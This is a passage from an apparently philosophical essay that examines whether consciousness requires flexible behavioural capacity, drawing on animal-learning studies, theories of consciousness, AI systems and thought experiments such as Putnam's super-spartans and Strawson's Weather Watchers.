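The argument also leaves open how much a conscious animal must be able to do. Lacalli suspects that consciousness first evolved to let memories of past harm stop an animal from, for example, feeding in a dangerous place. An animal with this ability and few others would vary its behaviour slightly but might be very bad at complex or new tasks.

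Another objection is that traits can outlive their function, like the ostrich's wing feathers. Branding, in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, considers the same objection using penguins, which have wings but can't fly, and thinks it fails. Most flightless animals have no wings, so if you knew only that an animal couldn't fly, it would be reasonable to guess that it had none. A biologist can also be more careful, and deny consciousness only to animals whose recent ancestors lacked the relevant abilities too. These replies protect a general rule by allowing exceptions to it, but the capacity claim allows none.

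Consciousness may also have no function. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) mentions the view that it is a by-product of something useful, such as a complex brain, or that it has survived by chance. The paper assumes that consciousness does have a function because this gives researchers something to test. That is a good reason to look for a function, but it isn't evidence that there is one. If consciousness is a by-product of a certain kind of brain, any animal with that kind of brain will be conscious, whatever it is able to do.

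Even if consciousness has a function, evolutionary reasoning alone can't easily identify it. The philosopher Christian de Weerd argues that such reasoning can't separate conscious from nonconscious processing. Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, replies that it doesn't have to be used alone, since biologists who study the evolution of the eye use what they know about human eyes. This is fair, but it means that the choice of which abilities to look for in animals still depends heavily on the human experiments, whose results are uncertain.

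### How unlimited associative learning works

Learning is an obvious candidate for a mark of consciousness. In 1882, the biologist George Romanes proposed that an animal shows it has a mind when it learns from its own experience. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka develop the most detailed modern version of this idea in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), which quotes a statement Romanes made in 1883.

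Romanes's criterion is too generous as it stands. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019) reviews evidence that a surprising amount of learning happens without consciousness. In one study, people saw pictures too briefly to be aware of them, and a shock followed. Their skin came to show signs of fear as soon as the picture appeared. In other studies, experimenters cut rats' spinal cords and shocked the legs below the cut. The rats learned to avoid the shocks, although no information about them could reach the brain.

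Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore look for a more demanding kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning. Associative learning means connecting one event with another, such as a buzzer with food, or an action with its result. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) lists five features that distinguish the unlimited kind. For example, a bee might visit a meadow where blue flowers that smell of lemon hold nectar, while unscented blue flowers and lemon-scented yellow ones are empty.

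1. The bee can learn about a compound stimulus. It lands where it finds blue and lemon together and passes over flowers that have only one of them.
2. The stimulus can be new. The bee has no inborn response to this colour and scent, and has never found food with them before.
3. There can be a gap in time. If an experimenter removes the flower and supplies the nectar a few seconds later, the bee still connects the two. This is trace conditioning, which in some human studies only the people who had noticed the relation managed to learn.
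4. What the bee has learned can serve as the basis for learning something else. If striped stones often lie beside the good flowers, it starts flying to striped stones, though no stone has ever fed it. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.
5. The bee can quickly revise the value of what it has learned. When the nectar in the lemon-scented blue flowers turns bitter, it soon stops visiting them, and it goes back if the nectar improves.

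The learning is "unlimited" because no animal could live long enough to form every association open to it. Ginsburg and Jablonka expect the five abilities to occur together because they rely on overlapping mechanisms. If so, brain damage that impairs trace conditioning should also impair the other four to some extent.

It takes some care to show that an animal has learned a compound and not just its parts. The imaginary bee could succeed by giving one point for blue and one for lemon, and landing only on a flower with two points. A harder task puts nectar in blue flowers that smell of lemon and in yellow flowers that smell of mint, and none in the other two combinations. Let b, l, y and m be the points for blue, lemon, yellow and mint, and let the bee land when the total is above T. It needs

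b + l > T and y + m > T, but b + m < T and y + l < T.

Adding the two inequalities on the left gives b + l + y + m > 2T, and adding the two on the right gives b + l + y + m < 2T. These can't both be true, so no points system works. A bee that solved the task would have to respond to the combinations themselves. Even this is not hard for a machine, which needs only a few extra units, each tuned to one combination.

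*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) makes roughly this objection. Ginsburg and Jablonka had cited an experiment in which octopuses received electric shocks for attacking a red ball. The octopuses learned to leave it alone but went on approaching white balls of the same shape. Other researchers studied the circuit behind this learning and found that their results fitted a simple model in which signals travel only forwards. If that model is right, the octopuses could have learned this without any of the elaborate processing that most theories associate with consciousness. This is a good objection to that experiment, which tested only a small part of the five things, but it does not settle whether an equally simple circuit could do all of them.

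### Why the test works in one direction only

Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they mostly agree on a list of features, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that together are enough to make something alive. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti looked for one observable property that could exist only if living things with all those features existed. He proposed unlimited heredity, the ability to produce endlessly varied lines of descendants. Researchers who find this property can infer that there is life without first having to define it.

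For consciousness, the corresponding list has eight items. The animal broadcasts information widely in its brain. It binds features into whole objects, attends selectively, represents the world and its own body, integrates information over time, evaluates things as good or bad, acts through a body, and distinguishes itself from everything else. The argument is then short:

1. A living organism with all eight features is conscious.
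2. A living organism needs all eight for unlimited associative learning.
3. So an animal capable of unlimited associative learning is conscious.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. On higher-order theories like Rosenthal's, an animal could have all eight features and still experience nothing if it could not represent its own mental states. The second premise is more plausible for some features than for others. The bee must combine colour and scent, and it must distinguish a flower that looms because the bee is approaching from one that the wind has blown closer. It is harder to say whether the bee needs a global workspace. The argument also applies only to organisms that evolved, and Birch and colleagues accept that people might build an artificial system that learns in this way but lacks most of the eight features.

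Birch and colleagues say they do not claim that any of the eight features is necessary for consciousness, and that their test can show which animals are conscious but not which aren't. This is because a longer and more demanding list makes it safer to say that anything with all the features is conscious, but riskier to say that anything without them is not. They also expect a grey area, as there is with life, where simple chemical systems have some of the features of living things and biologists can't agree what to call them.

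Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) go further in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, writing that the processes behind these capacities *constitute* minimal experience. If they mean this strictly, an animal without the processes has no experience. Since the list includes flexible values and flexible control of movement, something close to the capacity claim follows. But the consensus they appeal to doesn't support this, because people who agree that eight features are enough for consciousness may disagree completely about which of them are necessary.

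There is also little direct evidence for the link in humans, where it should be easiest to test. Birch and colleagues predict that people can learn about a stimulus in this way only if they consciously experience it. They suggest testing this with images that people can't consciously see, and with blindsight patients. When Birch reviewed the evidence in 2019, no experiment had convincingly shown such learning without awareness, but nobody had seriously looked for it. Two studies came close, and suggested that people can learn about new and compound stimuli unconsciously. Birch knew of no demonstration of unconscious second-order conditioning. He points out that if second-order conditioning, which snails can do, turned out to need consciousness, it might serve as a marker by itself.

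### Feinberg and Mallatt on complex brains

The neuroscientists Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt hold that consciousness emerged as complex brains evolved. Mallatt (2021) describes this theory, neurobiological naturalism, in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. Feinberg and Mallatt study raw experience without reflection. They try to identify the features of the nervous system that always accompany it, such as signals that pass back and forth between parts of the brain, and then to work out how those features produce it.

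Feinberg and Mallatt are much more willing than Birch and colleagues to say that an animal is *not* conscious. Their theory excludes animals whose brains are too simple, and presumably also those whose lineage has lost its brain, as penis worms seem to have done. But a vertebrate that could no longer plan or adapt after an injury might still have most of the brain features on their list, and the theory would then give no obvious reason to call it unconscious. The theory supports the capacity claim only for simple animals, which lack both the complex brain and the abilities.

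The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks that even requiring a complex brain for consciousness is a prejudice. Closer to Truth's *Andrews's Consciousness Without Complex Brains* reports that she compares it to the older belief that consciousness needs language, which researchers had to set aside before they could study consciousness in animals. Humans and other mammals probably inherited consciousness from a common ancestor, so studying monkeys and rats means studying the same case repeatedly, and features that mammals happen to share will look essential. Andrews and Birch speculate that sentience evolved three times, in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, but they can't rule out that it evolved once, in a tiny worm-like ancestor of all three that lived more than 500 million years ago. If that worm was sentient, sentience doesn't require many of the brain features supposed to be essential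 to it.

### Bees, roundworms and jellyfish

Honeybees are the best-studied of the animals near the boundary, and the evidence on them is encouraging but incomplete. Bees have learned to tell apart new visual patterns made up of several features and to associate particular patterns with particular outcomes. In tests of second-order conditioning, bees learn that one odour predicts a reward, then smell a second odour together with the first, and afterwards respond to the second alone. They also seem to manage a simple form of trace conditioning with odours, though Birch and colleagues are cautious about this because it is hard to be sure that a smell has gone by the time the reward arrives.

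Bees have passed most parts of the test separately, with pictures in one case and smells in the others. When Birch wrote his review, nobody had given them the combined task from the imaginary meadow, which requires second-order learning about a new compound. He concluded that it was premature to say bees are probably capable of unlimited associative learning. A year later, he and his co-authors called it a credible conjecture that bees have this ability. The two statements are compatible, but neither supports citing bees as a proven case.

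Hermit crabs, which are arthropods like bees, provide another kind of evidence. They live in shells they find. Branding describes experiments in which crabs gave up a better shell for a worse one if they had received shocks in the better one, but were slower to leave a good shell than a poor one. They appear to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, which a simple escape reflex would not do.

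The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons and can learn by association, but Ginsburg and Jablonka suspect that its learning is too limited to count as open-ended. Feinberg and Mallatt searched published research for signs that animals recognise and remember rewards and punishments, such as trading one motive off against another, as the crabs do, or giving themselves a painkiller or a reward when they can. Roundworms and flatworms appeared to do neither, so Feinberg and Mallatt concluded that they aren't conscious. Andrews interprets the same research differently.

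Negative conclusions like this one are risky because there are few studies. Ginsburg and Jablonka also conclude that slugs and snails lack open-ended learning, yet pond snails have shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes, and Birch and colleagues admit that further experiments could easily refute such conclusions. The philosopher Michael Tye argues from anatomy instead. He thinks that having only 300 neurons undermines the case for experience in the worm, just as finding no brain in your late friend Bob's skull would make you reconsider whether he had ever been conscious. But Bob's missing brain is persuasive because we know that brains matter in humans, and we have no comparable evidence about how many neurons are too few.

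The fingernail-sized Caribbean box jellyfish has more neurons than the worm but no central brain. Four knobs called rhopalia hang from its bell, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons, according to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*. It hunts tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots, which the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) describes as good but dangerous hunting grounds. The jellyfish judges a root's distance by how dark the root looks against the water. The same root looks paler in murky water, so a fixed rule would sometimes mislead the jellyfish.

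In 2023, Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and their colleagues found that the jellyfish could learn from what it saw to avoid bumping into an obstacle. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the journal that published the study, notes that nobody had convincingly shown before that an animal in the group that includes jellyfish could learn from the results of its actions. The team then tested the rhopalia directly, pairing a visual stimulus with a second stimulus that stood in for a collision. Five training sessions were enough for the rhopalia to learn the association, according to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*. When the researchers presented the two stimuli unpaired, the pacemaker in the rhopalium was no more responsive than usual. This control shows that the tissue had learned to connect the two stimuli and had not just become more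 excitable.

The jellyfish does well by Romanes's standard but poorly by Ginsburg and Jablonka's, because it learned about one simple visual cue and the experiment did not test compound cues or second-order learning. Its ability to learn to avoid harm is weak evidence that it has experiences, since a rat's severed spinal cord can also learn this and few people think the cord has experiences. Even if the jellyfish were conscious, it would not be an ideal counterexample to the capacity claim, because it can vary its behaviour to suit the water.

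### What a failed test shows

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when an animal fails a test, even a well-designed one. Some think the animal probably isn't conscious. In support of this view, Birch proposes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020) that conscious perception makes a certain cluster of abilities easier. If that holds across species, an animal that lacks the whole cluster is less likely to be conscious. In a review of crabs and their relatives, his group accordingly calls sentience unlikely when high-quality studies show that an animal lacks most of the indicators. Veit expects better studies to eventually give firm answers about insects, including negative ones.

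Others, including Andrews and Branding, think that a failure shows nothing either way. Branding compares the situation to studying only corkscrews and concluding that a device needs a screw to open a bottle of wine, when a pump can also push the cork out with air. Consciousness might likewise depend on different mechanisms, or serve different purposes, in different animals. Anyone can test the pump by trying it on a bottle, but there is no independent check for animal consciousness, because researchers need to know which animals are conscious to find out what consciousness requires.

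Some arithmetic shows what the two sides really disagree about. Let s be the proportion of conscious animals that would pass the test, and f the proportion of nonconscious animals that would. After an animal fails,

new odds that it is conscious = old odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f).

Suppose no nonconscious animal passes a test, so f is 0, and an animal has a 50% chance of being conscious before it takes the test. If 90% of conscious animals would pass, failing lowers that chance to about 9%. If only 10% would pass, failing lowers it to about 47%.

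Andrews and Branding therefore go slightly too far. If passing makes consciousness more likely, failing must make it at least a little less likely. But they are right that nobody knows how much less, because nobody knows s. The capacity claim is the claim that s equals 1 for a perfect test of flexible capacity. So someone who treats a worm's failure as proof that it feels nothing has assumed the capacity claim and can't use the worm to support it.

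In *All Animals are Conscious*, Andrews (2022) argues that searching for markers of consciousness will almost certainly lead researchers to conclude that any animal they investigate is conscious, even a sponge. She thinks they need a robust theory of consciousness and will get one only if they adopt the premise that all animals are conscious. They could then stop asking *whether* worms and bees are conscious and study how consciousness works in them. She means this as a research premise that later results could overturn, and in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* she writes that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

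Andrews's premise is far from widely accepted. In the preprint of their introduction, Fitch and colleagues gave sponges as an example of a species that isn't conscious, although the published version uses redwoods and mushrooms instead. Researchers who draw negative conclusions from failed tests would also say that the premise ignores evidence, since it gives a worm that fails every test the same starting point as a crab that passes several.

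A theory of consciousness has to explain the difference between conscious and nonconscious things, so it will go wrong if some of the animals classed as conscious are not. Someone who studied flight on the assumption that all birds fly would need an explanation that also covered penguins, and would probably conclude that wing shape hardly matters. Andrews can answer that the present practice has the opposite fault, because it starts from mammals and may leave out most of the animals that have experiences. Her premise is a reasonable way to correct for that, but it can't be used to refute the capacity claim, because any sponge or jellyfish offered as a counterexample would be conscious only by assumption.

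## Whether intelligence and consciousness come apart

The animals that scientists most confidently regard as conscious are mostly intelligent. Chandaria and colleagues name mammals, birds and perhaps cephalopods such as octopuses, and note that these are among the most flexible and adaptable animals. Scientists are least sure about roundworms, sponges, slime moulds and single cells, whose behaviour is limited and stereotyped.

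Chandaria and colleagues regard consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, so a simple organism could have vivid experiences while being able to do very little. They also mention a person in drugged-out bliss, but this example is weaker because the drug may remove only the wish to plan, not the ability. They suspect, though, that the two go together in practice because the same architecture supports both. If they are right, the pattern among animals is not a coincidence, and we have better reason to think that consciousness either performs flexible control or requires it.

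### An architecture that would serve both

Suppose a walker reaches a river and finds that a flood has washed away the footbridge. She can use three things that Chandaria and colleagues discuss, each of which is part of at least one theory of consciousness.

A world model represents how things are and how they would change. It lets the walker work out what would happen if she waded in at the bend, or at the shallows upstream, before trying either. According to predictive processing theories, the brain builds such a model by constantly guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting the guesses.

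A self-model represents the system that has it. For example, a walker simulating how she would cross a river has to take into account that she is short, carries a heavy rucksack and swims badly, or her simulation will be inaccurate. Attention schema theory is about one self-model, the brain's simplified model of its own attention, which helps the brain control what it attends to.

Self-monitoring means keeping track of how well one's thinking is going. The walker notices that she is only guessing at the depth because the water is muddy, so she tests it with a stick. When the stick doesn't touch the bottom, she gives up on that spot. Higher-order theories like Rosenthal's make consciousness depend on a kind of self-monitoring. Chandaria and colleagues describe general intelligence in similar terms, saying that a general system has to recognise when it is in unfamiliar territory, judge which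 of its abilities are relevant, check whether its approach is working and change course if it isn't.

Chandaria and colleagues then sketch how the theories might fit together. In their sketch, predictive processing builds a world model, the model's contents compete to enter a global workspace, and the system also models itself. They think the result looks very much like a blueprint for general intelligence. *On the Link Between Conscious Function and General Intelligence* supports them on a smaller scale, finding that global workspace theory, attention schema theory and information generation theory each relate conscious function to some aspect of general intelligence in humans.

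Chandaria and colleagues speculate that experience may be what self-monitoring is like from the inside. The walker's feeling of uncertainty would then be the monitoring itself, and a being that never monitored itself would feel nothing. But they also report a growing view among neuroscientists that the oldest form of experience was an organism's sense that its own condition was good or bad. Such feelings can help an animal behave flexibly, as when frustration makes it abandon a failing strategy. However, a creature could presumably feel unwell without monitoring its thinking, or without thinking at all. If the oldest experiences were like that, self-monitoring is unlikely to be what all experience has in common.

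Some evidence also comes from large language models, which are AI programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Chandaria and colleagues describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez et al. (2026) on synergy, which is information that several parts carry together and none carries alone. For example, you can't tell whether two light switches are in the same position by looking at only one. The models develop a highly synergistic core in their middle layers during training. Removing it harms their performance much more than removing a similar number of less synergistic parts. The human brain has a comparable core, and its ability to integrate information breaks down under anaesthesia.

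This is evidence that synergy matters for intelligence. It is less clear that it matters for consciousness, because people under anaesthesia lose the ability to think and act as well as the ability to feel, and the breakdown of synergy could explain either loss.

Even if the theories are right about the architecture, the capacity claim also requires that every conscious being has this architecture and that everything with this architecture has flexible capacity. The convergence argument shows only that the architecture *helps* with flexible capacity. Opera singers need strong lungs, and strong lungs help people run marathons, but many opera singers can't run a marathon. Similarly, a creature might have a world model that represented only light and dark and a self-model that represented only whether something was touching it, and neither would help it much in a new situation.

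### Shevlin's proposal

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher and one of Chandaria's co-authors, had already suggested a practical use for the connection. In *To build conscious machines, focus on general intelligence* (2019), he separates three questions: how physical systems can give rise to experience, which mechanisms make a state conscious rather than unconscious, and how to tell whether a given animal or machine is conscious. People may have to answer the last question before scientists agree on the other two, because the answer affects how we should treat animals and perhaps machines.

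*General Intelligence* therefore looks for a rule of thumb that supporters of different theories could share. Shevlin thinks this rule should be intuitively plausible, neutral between theories and possible to study scientifically. He proposes general intelligence, which he understands as a capacity for robust, flexible and integrated thought and behaviour. This is close to flexible capacity.

To see the reasoning behind the rule, suppose there are five theories, each with its own condition for consciousness, and nobody knows which is right. A system that can handle many kinds of problem probably meets several of the conditions, so it has a good chance of meeting the correct one. A system that can do only one simple thing probably meets few of them. We can therefore apply the rule without deciding which theory is right.

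Not all theories fit this rule, though. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, a very intelligent computer is less likely to be conscious than an animal with little intelligence. Integrated information theory doesn't fit the rule either, since it counts some very simple systems as conscious.

Shevlin goes further in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. He worries that a programmer could build a simple robot that satisfied a leading theory of consciousness, though hardly anyone would believe it was conscious. To avoid this, he suggests judging the whole system by its broad behavioural capacities instead of looking for one special mechanism inside it. Ordinary people already expect a conscious being to have some general intelligence, and a theory could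 make that expectation precise. He argues for respecting such expectations partly because many people think a theory of consciousness should systematise what we already believe about which beings are conscious.

Researchers can't use this proposal as evidence for the capacity claim, because it builds the connection between intelligence and consciousness into the test. Science also probably shouldn't defer so much to what people already believe, since biologists were right to overrule the belief that whales are fish. Shevlin does expect some ordinary beliefs to need revision, and he admits that his proposal is only a sketch. In particular, the proposal doesn't explain why some states of a single person are conscious and others aren't, since the person's general intelligence is the same in both cases.

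Shevlin also warns that a sign worked out from systems we already consider conscious will track consciousness only across the range those systems cover, a point Chandaria and colleagues repeat. You can estimate an eight-year-old's age fairly well from a chart of children's heights, but you can't use it to tell whether someone is thirty or sixty. General intelligence may likewise be a good guide to consciousness among mammals and birds and a bad one among worms. This matters here because the beings that could refute the capacity claim fall outside the range.

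The rule can also be useful even if intelligence and consciousness have no deep connection. The forum post *Google could build a conscious AI in three months* grants that people use creativity and flexibility as a guide when they don't know how something works inside, but denies that consciousness depends on either. Exceptions would disprove the capacity claim, but a rule of thumb can have exceptions and still be useful.

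### Being and doing

Seth, another of Chandaria's co-authors, is more doubtful about linking intelligence and consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he says that intelligence concerns what a system can do, whereas consciousness isn't primarily about doing anything. An ant that learns its way home across a desert arguably behaves intelligently, but whether the ant has any experiences is a separate question.

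Seth thinks people confuse intelligence with consciousness partly because of how they see themselves. Humans know they are conscious, believe they are intelligent and feel they are special, so they assume that intelligence and consciousness belong together. They then attribute consciousness to anything that shows a supposedly human talent, such as language. This may well explain why people find the connection obvious, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

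The distinction between being and doing doesn't settle the matter either, because a state and an ability can be different things and still always occur together. For example, being at 90 degrees is a state of a pan of water and cooking an egg is something the water does, but water at 90 degrees reliably cooks an egg. Seth himself says that consciousness and intelligence don't seem to be independent in practice, though he finds it plausible that the laws of nature would allow either without the other.

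His best example of a feeling that really does depend on intelligence is regret. To regret a choice, a person has to understand that she could have chosen differently and that things would then have gone better, whereas to be disappointed she only has to find that things have gone badly. So a being that can't compare plans plausibly can't feel regret, but this gives no reason to think that it can't feel disappointment, let alone that it can't feel pain.

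The same point limits the convergence thesis. Chandaria and colleagues mostly write about *rich* experience, and a being with little intelligence quite likely has a poorer range of experiences. The capacity claim is much stronger, since it denies that such a being has any experience at all.

### Which animals researchers recognise as conscious

The observation that clever animals tend to be conscious can be circular. If scientists think crows are conscious partly because crows are clever, they can't then use crows to show that consciousness and cleverness go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that people asked why they think their pets are conscious often point to humanlike behaviour. It also quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who warns against relying on "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates".

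Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and add that it biases the sample. Researchers identify conscious animals mainly by their similarity to humans, who are intelligent. This method therefore tends to pick out intelligent animals and may miss conscious animals that are not.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 200 conscious species, 100 flexible and 100 inflexible. Researchers recognise consciousness in 80 of the flexible species but only 5 of the inflexible ones. Of the 85 species they know to be conscious, 94% are flexible, although the true figure is 50%. If they recognised none of the inflexible species, the known cases would fit the capacity claim perfectly.

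Chandaria and colleagues reply that the case for consciousness in mammals and birds rests on more than cleverness. These animals have brain circuits that correspond to human ones, either inherited from a common ancestor or evolved separately. Their patterns of sleep and waking and their responses to anaesthetics resemble ours. Researchers can also stimulate a brain directly and measure how complex its response is. Mammals and birds also show pain and emotion, and deep brain stimulation produces corresponding emotional states in humans and other animals.

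This evidence does make it more reasonable to believe that a rat or a crow is conscious, and would do so even if neither animal were clever. The reply is much weaker for animals that are very different from humans. A roundworm has no brain circuits like ours, but that shows it lacks experience only if such circuits are necessary for experience. Its response to an anaesthetic wouldn't settle the question either, because a drug could stop the worm from moving whether or not the worm had been conscious before.

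To establish a correlation between consciousness and intelligence, researchers need reliable judgments about which animals are conscious, including the simple ones. But they are uncertain about most simple animals. Chandaria and colleagues describe roundworms and sponges as the animals we are least certain about, not as animals known to be unconscious. So the pattern they start from is partly a correlation between an animal's intelligence and people's confidence that it is conscious, which could exist even if every worm felt pain.

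Defenders of the capacity claim who rely on the independent evidence to avoid circular reasoning have to accept that it could also count against the claim. If anatomy and responses to anaesthetics can show that an animal is conscious however clever it is, they could in principle reveal a conscious animal with hardly any flexible capacity. In the invented example, such evidence would be most valuable if it raised the number of inflexible species recognised as conscious from 5 to closer to 100.

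The same bias may affect the theories. *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), also by Shevlin, points out that most theories are hard to apply beyond humans, because other animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the human architecture. Researchers have to decide which features of the human case are essential. They may treat self-monitoring as essential because consciousness needs it, or only because scientists developed their theories by studying creatures that are good at it. Chandaria and colleagues concede that their convergence may be an artefact of choosing markers that were sensitive to intelligence. They think they have shown that the architecture is useful for intelligence, but not that a system with the same architecture is more likely to be conscious.

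### Flexible machines as the reverse case

AI systems might show the reverse, that intelligence can exist without consciousness. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that some current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Chandaria and colleagues are more cautious, and say that language models have only a limited ability to detect when a problem lies outside their training. If Chen and his colleagues are right and these systems aren't conscious, flexible behaviour doesn't require consciousness.

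*On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras, 2022) uses machines to challenge Bertrand Russell's argument that other people have thoughts. Russell knew that his own thoughts caused his actions. He assumed that only thoughts could cause actions of that kind, and inferred that other people who acted similarly also had thoughts. A chess program that beats every human while experiencing nothing would be a counterexample to his assumption, at least for chess.

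Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras also suggest a severely autistic person as a counterexample in the other direction, since such a person is conscious but may fail at problems that a machine can solve. This doesn't refute the capacity claim, because a person can do worse than a machine on some problems and still have a great deal of flexible capacity. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras themselves say that behaviour can conceal how intelligent a person is. A few exceptions also wouldn't show that intelligence and consciousness are independent, which is what their title claims. Height, for example, still helps predict who is likely to be good at basketball, even though some tall people are bad at it.

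It is also uncertain whether current AI systems lack experience. Chandaria and colleagues' own model puts the probability that language models are conscious anywhere from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. Global workspace theorists may find it particularly hard to be confident that these systems lack it, because Gurnee et al. (2026) found something that behaves like a workspace within a single pass of information through a language model. It has limited capacity and makes its contents widely available. The result doesn't show that the model has the repeated feedback that several other theories require. Seth suspects that conscious and unconscious systems can develop similar abilities when they face similar problems, so the usual markers of consciousness may be least reliable for the most capable machines.

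If the machines are flexible and unconscious, they weaken the second step of the argument for the capacity claim, that consciousness performs flexible control or requires it. An unconscious machine that handled new problems would show that something else can perform this control, so people's need to be flexible would no longer explain why they are conscious. Consciousness might still perform it in animals, just as feathers help birds fly although aeroplanes fly without them.

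Such a machine would also refute the view that consciousness is the same thing as flexible control, because that view implies that anything with flexible control is conscious. A defender could instead say that consciousness is one particular kind of flexible control, which animals have and the machine lacks. On that revised view, the capacity claim could still be true, because the claim doesn't imply that everything flexible is conscious.

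## Whether behaviour can define consciousness

If the capacity claim were true by definition, we could assess it without studying bees or blindsight, just as we can know that no bachelors are married without surveying them. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought that words like "pain" are about behaviour. If they were right, something that could never behave in the relevant ways could not be in pain, whatever was happening inside it.

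### Pain as a disposition to behave

Philosophers call this view logical behaviourism. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traces it to a group of philosophers in Vienna around 1930, who took their model from arithmetic. Russell and Whitehead had shown how to treat numbers as sets, with one, for example, as the set of all one-membered sets. Mathematicians could then replace any statement about numbers with one about sets. The Viennese philosophers hoped to replace statements about minds with statements about behaviour in the same way. "Anna has toothache" would become a long statement about what Anna does and would do: she holds her jaw, she would groan if she bit on something cold, and she would say yes if someone asked whether it hurt. Anna can be in pain while she sits perfectly still because she still has a disposition to groan, as a dry match has a disposition to light even if it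 stays in the box.

Nobody carried out the translation, and by Putnam's time no philosopher still defended it in full. Many defended the weaker view that part of the meaning of "pain" is that people in pain normally behave in certain ways. The way children learn the word gives this view some support. A parent can teach "red" by pointing at something red, but can't point at a pain, only at a child who has fallen over and is crying.

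Even the full theory would do little to support the capacity claim. The behaviour it builds into the meaning of "pain" is mostly groaning and flinching, which are neither complex nor new. So if behaviourism were true, a conscious being would need some disposition to behave, but it could still be able only to cry and squirm. To derive the capacity claim from the meaning of the word, a behaviourist would have to say that "pain" means a disposition to behave *flexibly*, and nothing in the ordinary use of the word suggests this.

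### The super-spartans

Putnam replies to behaviourism by imagining "super-spartans", a community whose adults have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, sweat or grit their teeth. If you touch one with a red-hot poker, he tells you in a pleasant, even voice that the pain is intense. Super-spartans dislike pain as much as anyone else, and hiding it takes great effort of will, but they think they have important reasons for doing so.

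A behaviourist can answer that their children still cry, and that this is enough for the word "pain" to apply to the whole species. Putnam therefore supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and sharing their parents' views on self-control. One adult then converts to our way of life and begins to groan when he is hurt, though he reports that his pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist has to say that it is correct to ascribe pain to the whole species only because of this one convert. Putnam calls this absurd, which seems right.

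Super-spartans still talk about pain. In the last version of the story, people on the "X-world" have given up even that, and pretend not to know what the word means. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that he mustn't because it would disgrace his family, but he never shows any outward sign of the pain. If this story contains no contradiction, then being in pain doesn't by itself imply anything about how someone behaves, or even how he probably behaves, because that depends on what else he believes and wants.

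A behaviourist could try to include these other things by saying that the X-worlder *would* scream if he stopped believing that screaming was disgraceful. But "believing" is also a mental word, so it also has to be defined in terms of behaviour. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block mentions a similar objection, that wanting something can't just be a disposition to do whatever would get it. A thirsty traveller won't turn left towards a well if she doesn't know it is there. To say what she will do, we have to mention her beliefs as well as her desires, so we never arrive at a description of behaviour alone.

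If the X-world is coherent, a being can be in pain without showing any pain behaviour. We can't infer from this whether a being with very little ability could be in pain, because X-worlders are highly capable. They have political opinions, and they keep up a lifelong deception while in agony, which takes far more flexible control than groaning.

### The Weather Watchers

X-worlders could scream if they chose to. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes creatures that couldn't, called Weather Watchers. They are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They understand that they live in a world of objects in space, and they have sensations, thoughts, emotions and desires, such as a hope for sunshine tomorrow. But they have no physical means of behaving in any way, and Strawson adds that they aren't even disposed to behave.

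Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against the view that wanting something is a disposition to act. There may be less exotic counterexamples. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, suggests that people can have whimsical desires without any disposition to act on them, and a passing wish to have lived in ancient Rome might be one. He thinks deeper hopeless desires are weaker examples. A widow who wants her husband back can't bring him back, but the desire may still dispose her to do other things, such as keeping his coat in the hall.

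The Weather Watchers don't refute the capacity claim, for the same reason that locked-in patients don't. If a Weather Watcher sees an unfamiliar kind of cloud, remembers that similar clouds brought hail, and changes its forecast, it has dealt with a new situation entirely in its head. It therefore has flexible capacity even though it can't act.

If the idea of Weather Watchers is coherent, consciousness requires neither behaviour nor a disposition to behave. It might still require some capacity for thought, because Weather Watchers think a great deal. To test whether it does, we would have to imagine a Weather Watcher with no memory, forecasts or idea of space, whose only experience was feeling cold when the wind blew.

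Strawson's definitions allow for a creature like this. *'Mental'*, an earlier chapter of his book, defines a mental being as one that is capable of experience, and sets no condition on what else it can do. Strawson thinks that even a faint or rudimentary experience counts as an experience, just as any number greater than zero is positive, however small. He also imagines a creature that can hear, and that sorts round shapes from square ones with something as simple as a round hole and a square hole. Its hearing has nothing to do with its sorting, so a creature can have both an experience and an ability without either depending on the other.

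Strawson acknowledges that he is expounding an intuition rather than arguing for it. The intuition is also weaker for the reduced Weather Watcher than for the original. We can easily imagine being the original, because we have all sat still and thought about the rain. When we try to imagine feeling cold without any thoughts, memories or wishes, we probably imagine ourselves attending only to the cold, with all our usual abilities intact. The reduced creature may still be possible, but the ease of imagining the original doesn't show that it is.

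### Lewis's madman

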